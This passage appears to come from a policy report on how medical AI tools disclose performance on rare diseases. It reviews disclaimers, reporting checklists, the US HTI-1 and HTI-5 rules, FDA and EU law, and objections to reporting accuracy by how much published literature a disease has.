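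General disclaimers are vaguer still. ChatGPT has long displayed the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." An early version of OpenEvidence, a medical search engine for doctors, described itself as an "experimental technology demonstrator" that did not give medical advice. UpToDate, a clinical reference work, has called its content a "limited summary" that is not meant to be comprehensive. UpToDate's wording is the most useful because it warns that information may be missing, whereas ChatGPT's warns only of errors. But all three notices are the same for every disease, so a doctor reading about a syndrome with two known patients gets the same warning as one reading about cystic fibrosis.

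### Guidelines for research papers

Researchers can use several voluntary checklists to report studies of medical AI. None of those below requires results to be broken down by disease rarity or by the amount of published literature, though such results would fit naturally in some of them.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) wrote TRIPOD-LLM for studies that develop or evaluate language models in healthcare. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items. Researchers should identify the model and give the dates of the oldest and newest text used to develop and evaluate it. Readers can use those dates to help judge whether a test patient's case report could have been in the model's development data, but not to find out how many reports exist on each disease.

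CHART (2025) is a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice, with 12 items and 39 sub-items. Because a chatbot can change without notice, researchers should report its version and the dates of their questions. DECIDE-AI, by Vasey and colleagues (2022), is for early trials in which clinicians use an AI system with real patients. Researchers following it report who the intended users are, how the system handles missing or poor-quality input, and which errors occurred. The item on input covers a patient record with missing features but not a complete record of a disease with no literature, so a tool could meet the checklist even if its developers never tested a search that returns nothing.

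The model card is the best fit. Mitchell and colleagues (2019) proposed this short document in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, with sections on intended use, test data and known caveats. They also asked developers to choose the factors likely to affect performance and report results separately for each group. Their examples were mostly characteristics of people and conditions of use, but a developer could add literature tier as a factor without changing the format. The format doesn't require this, and a card that broke down results only by age and sex would look complete.

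Nguyen and colleagues call for benchmarks that separate diseases by prevalence. That would be an improvement, but benchmarks for retrieval tools should also separate results by literature tier.

### US rules

The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) issued a rule known as HTI-1. From January 2025, it required developers of certified electronic health record software to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. According to Nonalgorithmic, these include the tool's funding, intended population, known risks, training data and performance. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to a nutrition label.

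ONC has now repealed the model card requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, which appeared on 28 October 2026. The repeal takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the requirement is still formally in place in early December. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, developers will no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date or follow the rule's requirements for managing a tool's risks. The final rule drops the model cards even though it removes only 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 ONC had proposed.

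HTI-1 would have been only a partial solution for rare diseases. It did not require performance figures by rarity or literature tier, so a developer could have met it with a single figure like Fernlea's 78%. It also applied only to certified health record software and the tools supplied with it, so a doctor who opened a separate literature search tool in a browser had no right to a card. Hospitals can still ask for the card's information in a purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and they can also ask for a table of results by tier.

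The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as devices, but a 2016 law exempts certain tools that support clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on that exemption. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* describes this as giving them enough information that they do not rely primarily on the software. If a treatment suggestion is based on two brothers, a doctor probably could not review its basis without knowing that there were only two patients and that they were related. This is an inference from the general condition, which does not mention the number of patients.

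Another part of the guidance could cause problems for very rare diseases. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA now intends to be lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the agency does not define. If the only published patient took one drug, a search will find only one option. Developers should not treat the fact that it is the only published treatment as proof that it is the only appropriate one.

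The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example model card for AI software that the agency does regulate as a device. The draft is non-binding, and an FDA agenda puts the final version on its "B-list" of guidance to publish if resources allow.

### European law

In the European Union, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions usually counts as a medical device. EU guidance makes an exception for simple search, so a tool that only lists matching papers may fall outside the rules, but one that turns them into a ranked diagnosis is probably covered. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to state a device's intended purpose, its users and its remaining risks. Article 7 also prohibits claims that could mislead users about what a device does or how well it performs. Advertising that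 Fernlea "covers over 7,000 rare diseases" could breach Article 7, because the index holds no patients for nearly a quarter of the disorders on its list.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring tiered results. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must include its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for specific groups of people. Patients whose diseases have little published literature could reasonably count as such a group, but the Act does not mention rarity or published evidence. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to take effect in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028.

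None of these American or European rules explicitly requires developers to report results by rarity or literature tier. The EU's ban on misleading claims is probably the strongest existing reason to do so, because it covers what developers choose to advertise as well as what they must disclose.

### Objections to detailed disclosure

ONC argued against model cards in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025). Software developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards during care. ONC found no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened one, or that the cards had improved care. It had once estimated that greater transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years through better sepsis prediction alone, but it concluded that the expected benefits were not appearing. Developers of certified software also complained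 that the rules did not apply to other technology companies selling similar tools.

The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, though extending the rules to those companies would have addressed it as well as repeal did. The argument about evidence is weaker, because hospitals had been able to use the cards for less than a year when ONC published its proposal, and few would have had a reason to publish records of who opened them. ONC found no evidence of use and concluded that it had been wrong about the cards' value, which is close to the mistake of reading "no published case found" as "this does not occur".

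ONC is probably right that few doctors read model cards while treating patients. But Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on the proposal opposed the removal, and that some replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. These staff have more time to read a page of results and can decide not to buy a tool. The doctor needs only the part that applies to the current answer, such as "two patients, one family".

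Results for small tiers are worth publishing, even though developers can also object that they are too noisy. Fernlea got 6 of 20 endorsed answers right in the 1–4 tier, so its true accuracy there could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Even the upper end of that range is far below the 81–88% in the top tier. A purchaser can therefore be confident that Fernlea is much less reliable on diseases with few published patients. That is the main thing the table needs to convey, and leaving out the row would hide it.

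Noise is a bigger problem when purchasers compare products. Suppose two tools are each right 30% of the time in this tier, and their developers test them on separate groups of 20 patients. Their scores will differ by at least 15 percentage points nearly 40% of the time, and a hospital might choose the tool that scored higher by chance. Intervals help, but purchasers may ignore them. It would be better to test both tools on the same patients, with several hospitals pooling their cases to make the tiers larger.

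Disclosure also requires little extra work from developers who have audited their index and tested their fallback, because they already have almost every number in Fernlea's table. If developers cannot fill in the table, purchasers should know that too, because it means nobody has measured how the tool performs on the diseases with the least literature.
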